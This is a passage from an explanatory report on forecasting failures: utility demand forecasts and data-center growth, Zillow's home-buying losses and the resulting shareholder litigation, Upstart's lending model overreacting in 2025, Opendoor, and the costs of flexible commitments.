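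The 2008 recession caused much of the error and hit all 12 utilities at once, so the study is closer to one independent test of long-range forecasting than to 12. But the utilities also had several chances to correct their forecasts. They lowered them in later plans and still overestimated demand, because most expected the economy to recover as quickly as it had after earlier recessions.

The utilities made these forecasts with regressions on past sales, engineering models of buildings and appliances, or a mixture of the two, not with machine learning. Utilities with more complex models had somewhat smaller errors, but machine learning probably would not have solved the main problem, because it would have used the same wrong inputs. The later journal version, *Long term load forecasting accuracy in electric utility integrated resource planning*, names overly optimistic assumptions about economic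 growth as a key reason for the errors. About three-quarters of the utilities took their economic and population forecasts from outside sources.

Carvallo and colleagues also compared the forecasts with what the utilities built or bought. Together, the utilities added about as much capacity as they had planned, even though demand had stalled. Some of it replaced old plants, of which the utilities retired about 2.5 gigawatts. Carvallo and colleagues conclude that accurate forecasts may matter less for these decisions than people generally believe. Another possible explanation is that the utilities found it hard to change their plans once they had begun to carry them out. Most plans included high and low forecasts but generally didn't explain what the utility would do if either came true.

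### Building for data centers

Utilities are now making much larger commitments, and their five-year spending plans have grown by 20% in a single year, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer et al., 2025) adds up the forecasts that American grid planners file with the federal government. In 2022 the planners expected peak demand to grow by 24 GW over five years. By 2025 they expected it to grow by 166 GW, or about 15 times New York City's peak demand. Data centers account for about 90 GW of the expected growth.

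Machine learning plays little part in the data-center figures, although it is common in forecasts for the next day.

| Forecast | What it is based on | Machine learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities' data-center growth to 2030 | Customer requests and planning assumptions | No |
| Market analysts' data-center growth to 2030 | Chip shipments, projects under way, developers' information | Mostly not |
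| Research scenarios for 2030 | Data centers operating, under construction and announced | No |
| Electricity demand tomorrow | Recent demand and weather | Often |

American electricity use barely grew for almost two decades, so a model trained on past demand would have little to learn from. The main uncertainty is which proposed data centers developers will build. Canary Media reports that developers often propose the same project to several utilities while they look for the best deal, so several utilities can count it at once. In 2025 the utility AEP Ohio added requirements for data centers that wanted to connect, and the requests in its queue fell from 30 GW to 13 GW.

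Wilson and colleagues estimate that the 90 GW forecast is about 25 GW too high. They mainly compare it with a 65 GW projection that analysts based on expected chip shipments. But that projection dates from mid-2024, and forecasts have risen since. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), by the Electric Power Research Institute, projects that data centers will use between 9% and 17% of American electricity in 2030, up from 4% to 5% now. This range is 60% higher than the institute's earlier one. Wilson and colleagues also say that total growth could be higher or lower than the utilities expect.

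The forecasts also assume that new customers will use electricity almost constantly, with the new load averaging 96% of its peak. Large data centers served by Dominion, a Virginia utility, averaged 82% in 2024. Growth in off-peak demand explains part of the gap, but Wilson told Utility Dive that some of the assumptions are unrealistically high. A utility that accepted them would build too many plants meant to run around the clock.

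In May 2026, several large American grids cut their summer demand forecasts because data centers were connecting more slowly than expected, according to Bloomberg Government's *Slow Data Center Hookups Offer US Power Grids Summer Relief* (2026). They still expected demand to be 11 GW higher than the previous summer. A year's delay may mean that the projects are late rather than cancelled, which makes a large difference for a power plant that will run for decades.

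The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recommends that utilities plan for many possible futures instead of the most likely one. It suggests that if seven of nine scenarios call for a new power plant, the plant might be a safe bet. But the share of scenarios that call for a plant isn't the probability that it will be needed. Even if it were, a firm with the costs in the factory example should still wait at that probability, which is 78%. A utility has stronger reasons to build than that firm, since it must supply its customers and a plant takes years to complete. It needs to weigh the cost of a shortage against the cost of an idle plant, as in the newsvendor rule.

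### What flexibility costs

Firms can limit the damage from a bad forecast by committing in stages. Suppose the firm in the factory example builds a half-size factory now for $800, and the other half in a year only if the price rises. If the model's 90% chance is right, this plan is worth about $5 less than building everything now. If the model is overconfident and the true chance is 50%, the plan is worth $86 more, though waiting to build anything would be better still.

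However, two small factories usually cost more than one large one. If each half costs 5% extra, the staged plan loses $77 when the model is right and gains only $28 when the true chance is 50%. Once the extra cost exceeds about 7%, the staged plan is worse in both cases. Staging works better for things a firm can add in similar units, such as batteries or warehouse shelving, than for a nuclear reactor.

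Equipment that can do more than one job costs more. Ramey and Shapiro mention a car factory that paid 10% to 15% extra for machine tools that it could easily reconfigure. If the widget firm paid 10% extra, or $160, for a factory that could switch to another product, the extra cost would pay for itself only if that product made the factory worth at least $1,452 when the widget price is low, instead of $1,100.

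The right to cancel an order is worth more when the forecast is less certain. Suppose a firm orders specialized equipment for $10 million and has a 70% chance of needing it. If it doesn't need the equipment, it can resell it for 38% of the price, like the machine tools in the aerospace study, and lose $6.2 million. If the supplier lets the firm cancel for a 20% fee, the loss falls to $2 million. The right to cancel saves $4.2 million in 30% of cases, so it is worth up to $1.26 million. If the firm relied on an overconfident forecast that put the chance of needing the equipment at 95%, it would value the same right at only $210,000 and might turn down a good offer.

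Leases involve the same choice. Suppose a warehouse costs $1 million a year on a ten-year lease or $1.3 million a year on a lease the firm can end each year. Suppose also that the firm could sublet an unwanted warehouse for half the rent. The short lease would then be cheaper if the firm needs the space for six years or less, and the long lease would be cheaper for seven or more. The firm should therefore ask for a forecast of how long it will need the space, which a forecast of next year's volume doesn't provide.

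Some contracts move the risk to the customer, who often knows more about its own plans. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recommends that utilities require data centers to pay deposits, which discourage speculative requests, and to accept take-or-pay terms. These terms may drive some real projects to utilities that ask for less, and they protect other customers only if the data center's owner can pay. If demand for AI falls sharply, many owners could become unable to pay at once, so a utility still needs a limit on how much it builds for any one customer or industry.

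## Zillow's home-buying losses

Zillow runs an American website where people look up homes and their estimated values, and it makes most of its profit from real estate agents who advertise there. In April 2018 it also began buying homes for cash, repairing them and reselling them, under the name Zillow Offers. In November 2021 it announced that it was closing this business, after paying more for thousands of homes than it then expected to sell them for.

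### What Zillow had to predict

The Zestimate, Zillow's published home value, estimates what a home is worth today. To set an offer, Zillow Offers also had to predict what the home would sell for three to six months later, with little room for error. Zillow's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, a 2026 request for the U.S. Supreme Court to review a shareholder lawsuit, describes a plan to earn a small profit on each of many homes, because larger margins would have driven sellers away.

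A business like this can misjudge individual homes or the housing market as a whole. Suppose a company holds 10,000 homes worth $400,000 each, or $4 billion in all. If it typically misjudges a home's value by 5%, and the errors are independent, they almost cancel out, leaving an average error of about 0.05%, or $2 million in total. But if it expects house prices overall to rise by 3 percentage points more than they do, it is wrong about every home in the same direction and loses $120 million.

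Zillow could learn about its forecast errors on individual homes from thousands of sales, but it had much less evidence about its errors in forecasting the whole market. It had only 14 quarters to learn from between April 2018 and September 2021, and house prices rose through most of them.

### Three homes bought for each one sold

Zillow cut its inventory of homes by $643 million in the first nine months of 2020, during the pandemic, and then began buying again. Zillow's *Reported Consolidated Results* put the inventory at $491 million at the end of 2020 and $3.76 billion on September 30, 2021. In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. It paid for most of the growth with debt, and its borrowing under credit facilities rose from $670 million to $2.67 billion in the first nine months of 2021.

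At the third quarter's rate of sales, Zillow would have needed almost ten months to sell the homes it bought in that quarter. It forecast prices three to six months ahead. A home held longer than that costs more in interest, taxes and upkeep, and it sells at a date the forecast didn't cover.

Zillow had a financial reason to grow. In the third quarter, its home-buying segment spent $62.5 million on technology and administration, or about $20,600 for each home sold. At 5,000 sales a month, the same spending would have come to about $4,200 a home. According to the shareholders' complaint, Zillow had told investors that it aimed to buy 5,000 homes a month. It bought about 3,200 a month in the third quarter.

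As Zillow's inventory grew, any forecast error also cost more. Suppose the company plans on a 2% margin, and there is a 10% chance that resale prices come in at least 6% below the forecast. It then has a 10% chance of losing at least 4% of the value of its inventory, which is about $20 million on the homes it held at the end of 2020 and about $150 million on those it held nine months later.

### The pause and the closure

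The bad news came out over about two weeks, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's order in the shareholder lawsuit *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024). On October 17, 2021, Bloomberg reported that Zillow would buy no more homes for the rest of the year. Zillow confirmed this the next day, saying that shortages of labor and supplies had caused a backlog of renovations. On October 31, analysts at KeyBanc Capital Markets reported that Zillow was listing many of its homes (66%, according to Zillow's petition) for less than it had paid. On November 1, Bloomberg reported that Zillow wanted to sell about 7,000 homes to investors for about $2.8 billion.

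On November 2, Zillow (2021) announced the closure and said it would cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter. The chief executive, Rich Barton, said "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated." Stempel (2026) reports in *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action* that Zillow's share price fell 32% in two days.

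Zillow expected most of its further losses to come from homes it had not yet bought but was contractually obliged to buy. It sold 8,353 homes in the fourth quarter, but its inventory stayed at about 10,000, so it bought roughly 8,000 more. At the middle of its projected range, Zillow expected to lose about $30,000 on each of those homes.

### How much Zillow lost

Accounts of the episode often mix up several figures.

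| Figure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter write-down | $304 million | Reduction in the value of homes in stock |
| Third-quarter loss of the Homes segment | $422 million | The write-down plus the segment's other losses, before tax |
| Fourth-quarter write-downs | $93 million | Zillow had projected $240–265 million |
| Full-year loss of the Homes segment | $881 million | All of 2021, before tax |
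| Full-year loss of the whole company | $528 million | All of Zillow's businesses, after tax |

Zillow as a whole lost less than its Homes segment did because its website and advertising business made $545 million before tax, according to its annual results (2022).

Write-downs account for less than half of the segment's $881 million loss. Without the third-quarter write-down, the segment would still have lost $117 million that quarter. It lost $118 million in the first half of 2021, when house prices were rising fast, and $320 million in 2020. A better price forecast would have prevented the write-downs, but Zillow would still have needed many more sales, or lower costs, to make a profit.

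### The forecast that was too gloomy

The homes then sold faster and for more than Zillow had projected when it announced the closure. In a February 2022 shareholder letter, Zillow (2022) reported selling 8,353 homes in the fourth quarter, compared with the roughly 5,000 it had expected. Write-downs were $93 million, about $160 million less than the middle of the projected range. The letter gives total write-downs of $405 million for the two quarters, although the quarterly figures add up to $397 million.

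The second error was small relative to house prices. Zillow had about 18,000 homes that it either sold in the fourth quarter or still held at the end of it. At $400,000 each, they were worth about $7 billion, so the $160 million error was a little over 2% of their value. An error of this size is enough to more than halve a projected loss when the company's margin is close to zero.

Zillow may also have deliberately estimated its losses cautiously. A company closing a business has little reason to be optimistic, because investors forgive a loss that turns out smaller than announced more easily than one that grows.

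Even at the higher prices, Zillow lost an average of $24,738 on each home it sold in the fourth quarter, or about 6% of the sale price, after repairs, holding costs and selling costs but before interest. The higher prices also don't show that closing the home-buying business was a mistake. Barton's stated reason was that the results were too volatile, and an error of $160 million in three months fits that reason, even though it was in Zillow's favor.

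### Rival explanations

Zillow blamed its losses on unpredictable house prices. The shareholders who sued say that managers overrode the pricing model to buy more homes, and that the company then couldn't get them renovated. Economists who study instant home buyers blame adverse selection, and other critics blame Zillow's growth target. Several of these explanations may be true, but the evidence for them varies.

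| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Zillow paid too much for homes in the third quarter of 2021 | Zillow admits it |
| Zillow adjusted its model's prices upward | Zillow admits it and says the aim was to avoid offers that were too low |
| The increases reached 7%, and their purpose was to buy more homes | Shareholders allege it |
| Zillow had a backlog of renovations | Zillow admits it |
| Lower pay for contractors caused the backlog | Shareholders allege it; Zillow blamed shortages of labor and supplies |
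| Zillow misled its shareholders | Shareholders allege it, Zillow denies it, and no court has decided |
| Zillow failed to show that its statements had no effect on its share price | The district court found this, and an appeals court upheld it |

### Were prices unpredictable?

Zillow explains the losses more fully in its petition than it did in November 2021. It says house prices at first rose faster than ever before, so it raised its offers to keep them from being too low. When price growth slowed sharply in the summer of 2021, those increases left Zillow paying more for homes than they later sold for.

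The accounts partly support this, since they show a change in the summer, as Zillow says. In the first half of 2021 the Homes segment kept 8.7% of its revenue after the cost of the homes it sold. In the third quarter it kept 5.7% before the write-down, which turned that margin into a large loss.

The 8.7% margin is weak evidence that Zillow's forecasts were accurate before the summer, because a company that overpays by 4% can still make money if prices rise by 10% before it resells.

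The delay between purchase and resale made the error harder to catch. If a home takes four months to resell, the company keeps buying for four months before it learns from the sale that it overpaid. At the third-quarter rate, it would buy about 13,000 homes in that time. Zillow could have used quicker signals, such as the prices at which similar homes were going under contract, but these are less certain than its own sales.

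Barton's remark implies that the forecasts were overconfident, since errors were larger than the company had planned for. Zillow itself describes the earlier price growth as unprecedented, and a calibrated forecast made during such a boom would give a slowdown a fair probability, even though nobody could have known which month it would come. Zillow was also buying more homes, although hard-to-predict prices are a reason to buy fewer.

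### Project Ketchup

According to the district court's summary of their complaint, shareholders alleged that Zillow had fallen behind rival home buyers by late 2020 and early 2021 and responded with Project Ketchup, a program meant to speed up purchases. Until then, Zillow had based its offers on an algorithm and the judgment of specialized pricing analysts. Under the program, purchasing managers allegedly added overlays that raised the algorithm's price by as much as 7%.

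Purchases more than doubled in one quarter. Zillow told investors that strong consumer demand and better pricing models, including a new neural-network version of the Zestimate, caused the increase. The complaint alleges that the overlays were responsible.

Overlays of this size could have had such an effect. In the earlier example, an instant home buyer that offered 6% less than its estimates bought from half of the owners and paid 2.0% less than the homes were worth. If it had raised every offer by 7% of the home's value, 92% of owners would have accepted, and it would have paid 1.8% more than the homes were worth.

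According to the complaint, Zillow disclosed in November 2021 that it had overpaid by 5% to 7% on average. The shareholders point out that this is about the size of the overlays, but a slowdown in price growth can produce the same figure. Suppose the model expects the price of a $400,000 home to rise by 1.5% a month, reaching about $424,500 in four months. If prices stay flat, the home sells for about 6% less than the forecast, even without an overlay.

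Zillow and the shareholders who sued it agree that the company adjusted its prices upward and that the prices ended up too high, but they disagree about the purpose. Zillow says it was correcting a model whose estimates had been too low, while the shareholders say it was trying to buy more homes. The financial effect is the same either way, but the purpose matters for preventing a repeat. An adjustment meant to correct the model should shrink as soon as the model's errors do, whereas one meant to reach a purchase target has no such limit.

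Even an honest correction was risky. In the studies of forecast adjustments described earlier, people who raised a forecast often raised it too far, and some raised it only because the previous forecast had been wrong. Zillow's account of its own adjustments fits this pattern.

Comparing the model's forecast before any overlay, the offer, and the resale price for each home could show how much harm the overlays did. If the unadjusted forecasts were close to the resale prices, the overlays caused most of the loss. If the unadjusted forecasts were also about 6% too high, the model had missed the slowdown. None of the court filings discussed here, from either side, includes this comparison.

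### The renovation backlog

The complaint also alleges that under Project Ketchup, Zillow ordered less work on each home and paid contractors lower rates. Many contractors then did less work for Zillow or turned its jobs down. Zillow accumulated homes it could not yet sell, which raised its holding costs and left it more exposed when the market slowed. Zillow had told investors in August 2021 that its renovation costs were falling because of lasting improvements in its operations.

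Zillow admitted the backlog but blamed it on the economy. In November 2021 it said that its home sales had brought in $1.2 billion in the third quarter, instead of the $1.45 billion it had forecast, mainly because it had limited capacity to renovate and resell homes.

Zillow started 49% more renovations in the fourth quarter than in the third and completed 39% more. It would have struggled to do this within three months if a national shortage of workers had been the main obstacle, so the obstacle was probably at least partly within its control. This doesn't show that low pay was the cause. Zillow had also stopped signing contracts to buy more homes, so its staff had more time for the ones it already had.

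The backlog can't explain the whole write-down, because Zillow wrote down homes it had bought in the same quarter, many only weeks earlier. Delays do make forecast errors larger, since homes sell later and the company pays to hold them longer.

### Adverse selection and growth targets

Adverse selection probably hurt Zillow too, since the model by Buchak and colleagues predicts that it is worst in very fast markets like the one in 2021.

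But it would have done so in every quarter, so it doesn't explain why the large loss came in the third. It may have worsened in the summer. When price growth slows, local owners and their agents may notice before a model trained on past sales does. They are then more likely to accept offers still based on the faster growth. A sudden rise in accepted offers can therefore be a warning that the offers have become too generous. Zillow told investors that its own rise in purchases was a success.

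Critics who blame the growth target add that rival companies slowed their buying earlier than Zillow did. If so, this counts against the explanation that prices were just unpredictable, because the rivals faced the same market. Managers with a target of 5,000 homes a month have a reason to treat a slowdown as temporary and keep buying. Unlike unpredictable prices or adverse selection, the target also explains why Zillow might have left its overlays in place after the reason for them had passed.

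The most plausible account combines these explanations. Price growth slowed, but Zillow's offers still assumed faster growth. Its rapid buying multiplied the cost of that error, and the backlog delayed the sales that would have revealed it. The public evidence doesn't show how much of the loss each factor caused.

### Jaeger v. Zillow

Shareholders sued Zillow and three executives on November 16, 2021. The lead plaintiff was Jeremy Jaeger, who had bought 12,500 Zillow shares that October and November. The shareholders allege that Zillow hid the overlays and the cuts in renovation work while it praised its pricing models and its lower costs.

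Investors who accuse a company of fraud normally have to show that they relied on its false statements. In a class action, American courts presume that the share price reflects the company's public statements, so everyone who bought at that price relied on those statements. The company can defeat the presumption by showing that its statements had no effect on the price. Zillow's share price barely moved when the company made the disputed statements. The shareholders argue that the statements kept the price from falling, and that the drop in November shows how large that effect was.

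Zillow mainly replies that the bad news did not correct its earlier statements. When it paused and then closed the business, it said nothing about overlays or reduced renovations, so, it argues, the fall in its shares can't show how investors would have reacted if it had disclosed them in August. Zillow adds that most or all of the fall came from closing a major business, which it had not yet decided to do in August. It also argues that its earlier statements were general and that it had always told investors it was putting growth ahead of profit on each home.

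The district court rejected the reply about the share price and certified the class on August 23, 2024. The class covers people who bought Zillow shares between August 5 and November 2, 2021, and lost money as a result. The order's account of Project Ketchup comes from the complaint, and the court did not rule on whether that account is true.

In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the decision in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2025). Zillow had argued that it first revealed the manual overlays on November 9 and 17, 2021, after the period the lawsuit covers. The judges held that the earlier news was still related closely enough to Zillow's statements. Zillow had said it was making progress on its pricing models, and three months later it closed the business because it couldn't forecast prices accurately. The court wrote that the earlier statements "may have obscured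 how Zillow's pricing model misfired," but it did not find that they had.

Zillow petitioned the Supreme Court on June 5, 2026. It argued that the Ninth Circuit had applied a looser test than the federal appeals court in New York, and that companies would have to settle weak cases because a trial could cost them billions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supported Zillow. Jaeger replied in *Brief in Opposition* that companies rarely confess fully to a fraud, so requiring later news to contradict earlier statements exactly would protect half-truths. The brief says that Zillow wrote down more than $568 million of homes. That figure is roughly the third-quarter write-down plus the top of Zillow's projected range for the fourth quarter. The actual total was about $400 million.

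On October 5, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear *Zillow Group, Inc. v. Jaeger* (2026), which left the Ninth Circuit's decision in place without approving its reasoning. A district judge had already scheduled the trial for September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*.

The trial is now unlikely to take place. On October 28, 2026, Zillow announced that it would pay $212.5 million in cash to settle the case, as Stempel reports. Zillow did not admit wrongdoing and expects insurance to cover about $48 million. The settlement still needs a judge's approval. Hagens Berman (2026), the law firm for the shareholders, believes it is the largest securities settlement in that court's history.

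The settlement is only weak evidence about who was right. It is about half the size of the write-downs, which is a lot to pay over a baseless claim, but Zillow risked a far larger verdict. Its lawyers said in a court filing that the business "simply did not work out as the company had hoped" (Wolfe, 2026, *US Supreme Court won’t hear Zillow’s bid to escape investor class action*). If the judge approves the settlement, no jury will decide whether Zillow's managers raised the model's prices to make them more accurate or to buy more homes.

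## Failures in lending, home buying, warehousing and stock control

Zillow's errors left it holding houses worth less than it had paid. The American lender Upstart reported the opposite kind of error in 2025, when it turned away borrowers because its model gave too much weight to a small change in the economy. Investors have sued Upstart over this model and an earlier one.

### How Upstart's forecasts become loans

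Upstart runs an online marketplace for personal loans, car loans and home equity credit. Its model forecasts how likely each applicant is to repay, and the forecast determines whether the applicant gets an offer and at what interest rate. Upstart (2025) reported in its third-quarter results that more than 90% of the loans involve no human work at the company.

Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a quarterly filing, reports that investment firms bought 61% of the loan volume in the first half of 2026, banks and credit unions kept or bought 31%, and Upstart held 8%. Upstart earns most of its revenue from fees, which were about 7.6% of the amount lent in the third quarter of 2025. The outside funders therefore bear most of the defaults if the model underestimates risk, while Upstart loses fees if the model overestimates it.

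For each loan, Upstart calculates a target return, which is what the funder should earn after expected defaults and early repayments. It later compares the targets with the results, so investors can see part of the model's record. In mid-2026 it expected personal loans made from April 2023 to March 2024, and in the last quarter of 2024, to fall short of target. It expected loans from the other seven quarters up to March 2026 to earn returns in line with target.

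Upstart still expects equal investments in each of the 12 quarters to earn about 10.8% a year overall, in line with its target, so the shortfalls must be small or offset by better quarters. It attributes the later improvement to stricter lending, a steadier economy and better models, but its figures don't separate their effects. Most of these returns are still forecasts, because many of the loans have years left to run.

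### The 2022 lawsuit

An investor first sued Upstart in May 2022. According to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse, a database of shareholder lawsuits, the complaint alleged that Upstart's model could not adequately account for economic factors such as interest rates, which affect the price at which loans sell, and that fewer applicants ended up with loans as a result. The complaint also alleged that Upstart would probably have to fund loans with its own money (Bloomberg Law, *AI Lending Platform Upstart Hit With Investor Suit on Stock Drop*, 2022).

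A lending model of this kind needs to forecast both how many borrowers will default and what return investors will demand. Suppose 8% of a group of borrowers will default on a one-year loan and repay nothing. If investors want a 7% return, the other borrowers must pay 16.3% interest. If investors want 11%, the rate must be 20.7%, even though the borrowers are no riskier. A lender that had already made $10,000 loans at the lower rate could then sell them for only about $9,640 each, losing about $360 a loan even though its default forecast was exactly right.

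In its filing, Upstart blames the economy, saying that investors became reluctant to fund loans in 2022, largely because of economic worries, and that rising rates made its offers more expensive, so fewer people wanted them. This explanation and the lawsuit's claims could both be true, since the lawsuit is about what Upstart told investors its model could do. Upstart has since arranged longer-term funding, which now covers more than half of its loans. In 2023 it introduced the Upstart Macro Index, which measures how economic conditions affect its loans.

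The investor dropped the first suit in July 2022, and a related one continues in Ohio. The judge there dismissed part of it in 2023 and certified a class of investors in March 2025. No court has decided whether the allegations are true. Upstart says the claims have no merit.

### Model 22 and the summer of 2025

In early May 2025 Upstart launched Model 22, a new version of its model. Its conversion rate, the share of loan inquiries that became loans, rose from 19% in the first quarter to 23.9% in the second. Upstart credited the model and raised its revenue forecast for the year. The table tracks that forecast, using figures from *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws*, which an investor filed in 2026.

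| Date of forecast | Revenue for 2025 | Part of it from fees |
|---|---|---|
| February | $1.000 billion | $920 million |
| May | $1.010 billion | $920 million |
| August 5 | $1.055 billion | $990 million |
| November 4 | $1.035 billion | $946 million |

Upstart's economic index rose modestly in July and August. The company's model approved fewer people, set higher rates and sometimes offered smaller loans. Applications rose more than 30% from the previous quarter to over 2 million, according to the *UPST Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), but the conversion rate fell to 20.6%.

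Upstart arranged about $2.9 billion of loans in the quarter. Analysts had expected $3.3 billion, according to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025). The fall in the conversion rate is large enough to explain the gap. Upstart made 428,056 loans, averaging about $6,700. At the second quarter's conversion rate, the same inquiries would have produced about 69,000 more loans, worth roughly $460 million, for a total of $3.3 billion. Fees on those additional loans would have been about $35 million.

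That estimate probably overstates the model's role. Upstart said it had marketed to people less likely to be approved, so even an unchanged model might have converted fewer of them. The $3.3 billion also came from the analysts. Upstart's own revenue forecast for the quarter was $280 million, and it took in $277 million.

Upstart's share price fell 9.7% the next day, removing about $440 million from its market value. The company had still made a profit of $32 million, three times what analysts expected, and its lending was 80% higher than a year earlier. One bank's analysts lowered their estimate of its 2026 earnings by only about 1%. Investors may have been reacting less to the lost fees than to learning how much a change in Upstart's model could affect its revenue.

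### Why a lending model can overreact

Paul Gu, then Upstart's chief technology officer, told analysts that the company had built its models to respond as fast as possible to new repayment patterns, including those of particular groups such as federal employees. He said this could make the model too responsive, partly because of sampling error.

Suppose a lender tracks a group of 2,500 borrowers, of whom 4% normally miss a payment each month. The share will typically vary by about 0.4 percentage points by chance, and about one month in 40 it will reach 4.8% or more. If the lender tracks 50 such groups, about one of them will reach that level in a typical month even if nothing has changed. A model that responds to every such increase will keep raising rates for borrowers who are no riskier than before. Tracking smaller groups reveals real trouble sooner but increases the random variation.

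Gu said Upstart had found ways to cut this measurement error by about half. A lender using simple averages would need four times as many loans to do the same. A less noisy signal lets a model respond quickly with fewer false alarms. Slowing the model down would also reduce false alarms, but it would delay the response to a real downturn.

Like Zillow's errors about the whole housing market, errors about the whole economy don't cancel out, so they matter more than errors about one group.

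### Was it the model or the managers?

Upstart's executives gave several accounts on the same call. Dave Girouard, then the chief executive, said the system was behaving as designed, and also that it was "maybe overreacting." Gu said the company had been "knowingly making a choice with our model" to be more conservative early in the quarter. This could mean that managers tightened the model by hand, which would be an overlay, or that they had earlier chosen a design that would tighten by itself. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies called the explanation confusing.

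It is also uncertain whether the model was wrong about risk. If it had greatly overestimated the danger, the loans it approved should be earning well above their targets, because borrowers paid for losses that never came. Upstart expects its 2025 loans to earn returns in line with their targets, and it described its economic index as still elevated in June 2026. The people it rejected might have repaid, but nobody can observe loans that Upstart never made. Approving a small random share of rejected applicants, the holdout method described earlier, would have given the company some evidence.

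### The second lawsuit

Bloomberg Law's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026) reports that Anthony Dunn, an investor, sued Upstart on April 7, 2026. His complaint alleges that Upstart's Model 22 often overreacted to bad economic news, and that the company hid this while praising the model's accuracy.

The dates are his strongest point. Upstart raised its forecast on August 5, five weeks into the quarter, and Gu later said the model had been more conservative early in the quarter. The executives may therefore have known that approvals were falling. But five weeks of data might have looked like ordinary variation, especially while applications were growing so fast. The complaint also says that Girouard sold more than $13.5 million of shares during the period, which gives him a possible motive but doesn't show what he knew.

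The case is before Judge James Donato in the Northern District of California, according to Law360's *Dunn v. Upstart Holdings, Inc. et al* (2026). It was at an early stage in mid-2026. Berger Montague (2026), a law firm that represents investors, listed it as pending and gave June 8 as the deadline for applying to lead it. Upstart describes the older lawsuit at length in its filing for that quarter but doesn't mention Dunn's, and says it faces no other case that it expects to have a material effect.

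### Refusing good loans and holding bad ones

The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on lawsuits against company directors, calls the case surprising because its writer would have expected a lender like Upstart to get into trouble by lending too freely.

A lender can stop refusing good loans as soon as it notices the mistake. Upstart's tightening affected the third quarter and part of the fourth. PYMNTS's *Upstart Loan Originations Jump 50% as It Preps Bank Launch* (2026) reports that by the second quarter of 2026 its lending was 50% higher than a year earlier. A lender that has approved too many bad loans can tighten its rules just as quickly, but it still owns those loans and must collect on them for years or sell them at a discount, as companies do with unwanted factory equipment.

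The two errors also differ in cost per loan. On an average loan of $6,700, Upstart gives up about $500 in fees if it refuses a good borrower. If a borrower defaults after repaying half, the funder loses about $3,300. Girouard reasonably said that a model that overreacts is better than one that underreacts. But the comparison also depends on how often each error happens, and a model that overreacts every few months could cost more than one that misses a rare downturn.

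Forecast errors also affect Upstart and its funders differently. If losses on $3.3 billion of loans were two percentage points higher than forecast, the funders would lose an extra $66 million, while Upstart would already have collected most of its fees. Upstart therefore gains in the short run from a model that underestimates losses, but it needs funders to keep financing its loans, and in 2022 many held off.

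Wrongly refused loans are harder to detect than bad loans because they never appear in the accounts as missed payments or losses. They lower the conversion rate, but that rate would also fall if applicants really had become riskier. Outsiders noticed Upstart's error because the company had published a revenue forecast and analysts had published estimates of its lending. A private lender that made the same mistake might have recorded only a drop in lending that summer.

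### Opendoor

Opendoor, like Zillow, used pricing algorithms to buy homes, and it stayed in the business after Zillow left. When the housing market cooled in 2022, Opendoor too had to write down the value of homes it owned.

Opendoor's survival is weak evidence that its forecasts were better than Zillow's. Zillow could close its home-buying business and keep a profitable website. Buying and selling homes was Opendoor's main business, so closing it would have meant closing most of the company. Two firms with equally good forecasts could have made different choices for that reason alone.

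Investors sued Opendoor too, alleging that it had misled them about its pricing algorithm. A federal judge in Arizona approved a $39 million settlement in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Opendoor’s $39 Million Investor Settlement Gets Final Court Nod* (2026). The settlement covers people who bought shares traceable to documents from the 2020 merger that took Opendoor public or from its 2021 share offering. The dispute was therefore over how Opendoor had described the algorithm before the 2022 write-downs, and the settlement did not establish whether the algorithm priced homes badly.

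### Warehouses and stock

Excess warehouse space and the wrong stock are harder to blame on a forecast. Amazon had more warehouse space than it needed in 2022, but spare space can follow from a good forecast and a sound decision. A firm that builds to the 80% quantile of forecast demand, as in the earlier plant example, will have spare room about 80% of the time if its forecast is calibrated. Showing that the forecast failed would require knowing the forecast range and the level the firm chose to build to.

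Nike's supply-planning software failed in 2001. Such software can forecast demand, turn the forecast into factory orders and send the orders, among other jobs. A faulty installation that sends an order twice fills a warehouse just as a forecast of double the real demand does, so identifying which step went wrong requires comparing the forecasts with the orders. Neither event is good evidence about automated forecasting, so the comparison below leaves both out.

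### The cases compared

| Case | What the company forecast | What it committed | What changed | What it lost | How far the evidence blames the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstart, 2022 | Repayment and the price of loans | Mostly funders' money | Rates rose and funders held back | Loan volume | Investors allege it; Upstart blames the economy |
| Upstart, 2025 | Repayment | Marketing, and a public revenue forecast | Its economic index rose modestly | Perhaps $35 million in fees in one quarter | Upstart says the model may have overreacted |
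| Opendoor | Home resale prices | Money for homes | The housing market cooled in 2022 | Write-downs, and a $39 million settlement | Investors alleged it was misdescribed; settled |
| Zillow, 2021 | Home resale prices | $3.76 billion of homes | Price growth slowed | About $400 million in write-downs | Partly; managers also raised its prices |

These cases can't show how often forecasting systems fail. All of them involve publicly traded companies, and they became known largely because share prices fell and investors sued. A company whose model saves it 2% on inventory every year has no reason to announce it, and may want to keep it from competitors. A private firm that loses money on a bad forecast usually has no duty to explain why.

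The selection of cases also favors certain kinds of failure. Companies that advertise their AI are more likely to be sued over it, and the D&O Diary counted eight AI-related shareholder suits in the United States by early April 2026. If a lender that never mentioned its model made Upstart's mistake, its investors would probably hear only that demand had been weak. Large, sudden losses get reported, while a retailer that orders 3% too much of everything for ten years may never notice. Buying or lending too much is also easier to detect than buying or lending too little, because unsold houses and bad loans appear in a company's accounts, unlike missed sales.

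## Testing a forecasting system before and after it is used

Zillow found out how wrong its price forecasts were when it sold the homes it had bought. A firm can find some errors earlier and more cheaply with a backtest, which runs the forecasting system on past dates using only what was known at each date. Leaks of later information can distort a backtest, and large, rare decisions provide too few outcomes to show much about accuracy, so firms need other tests as well.

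### Building a backtest

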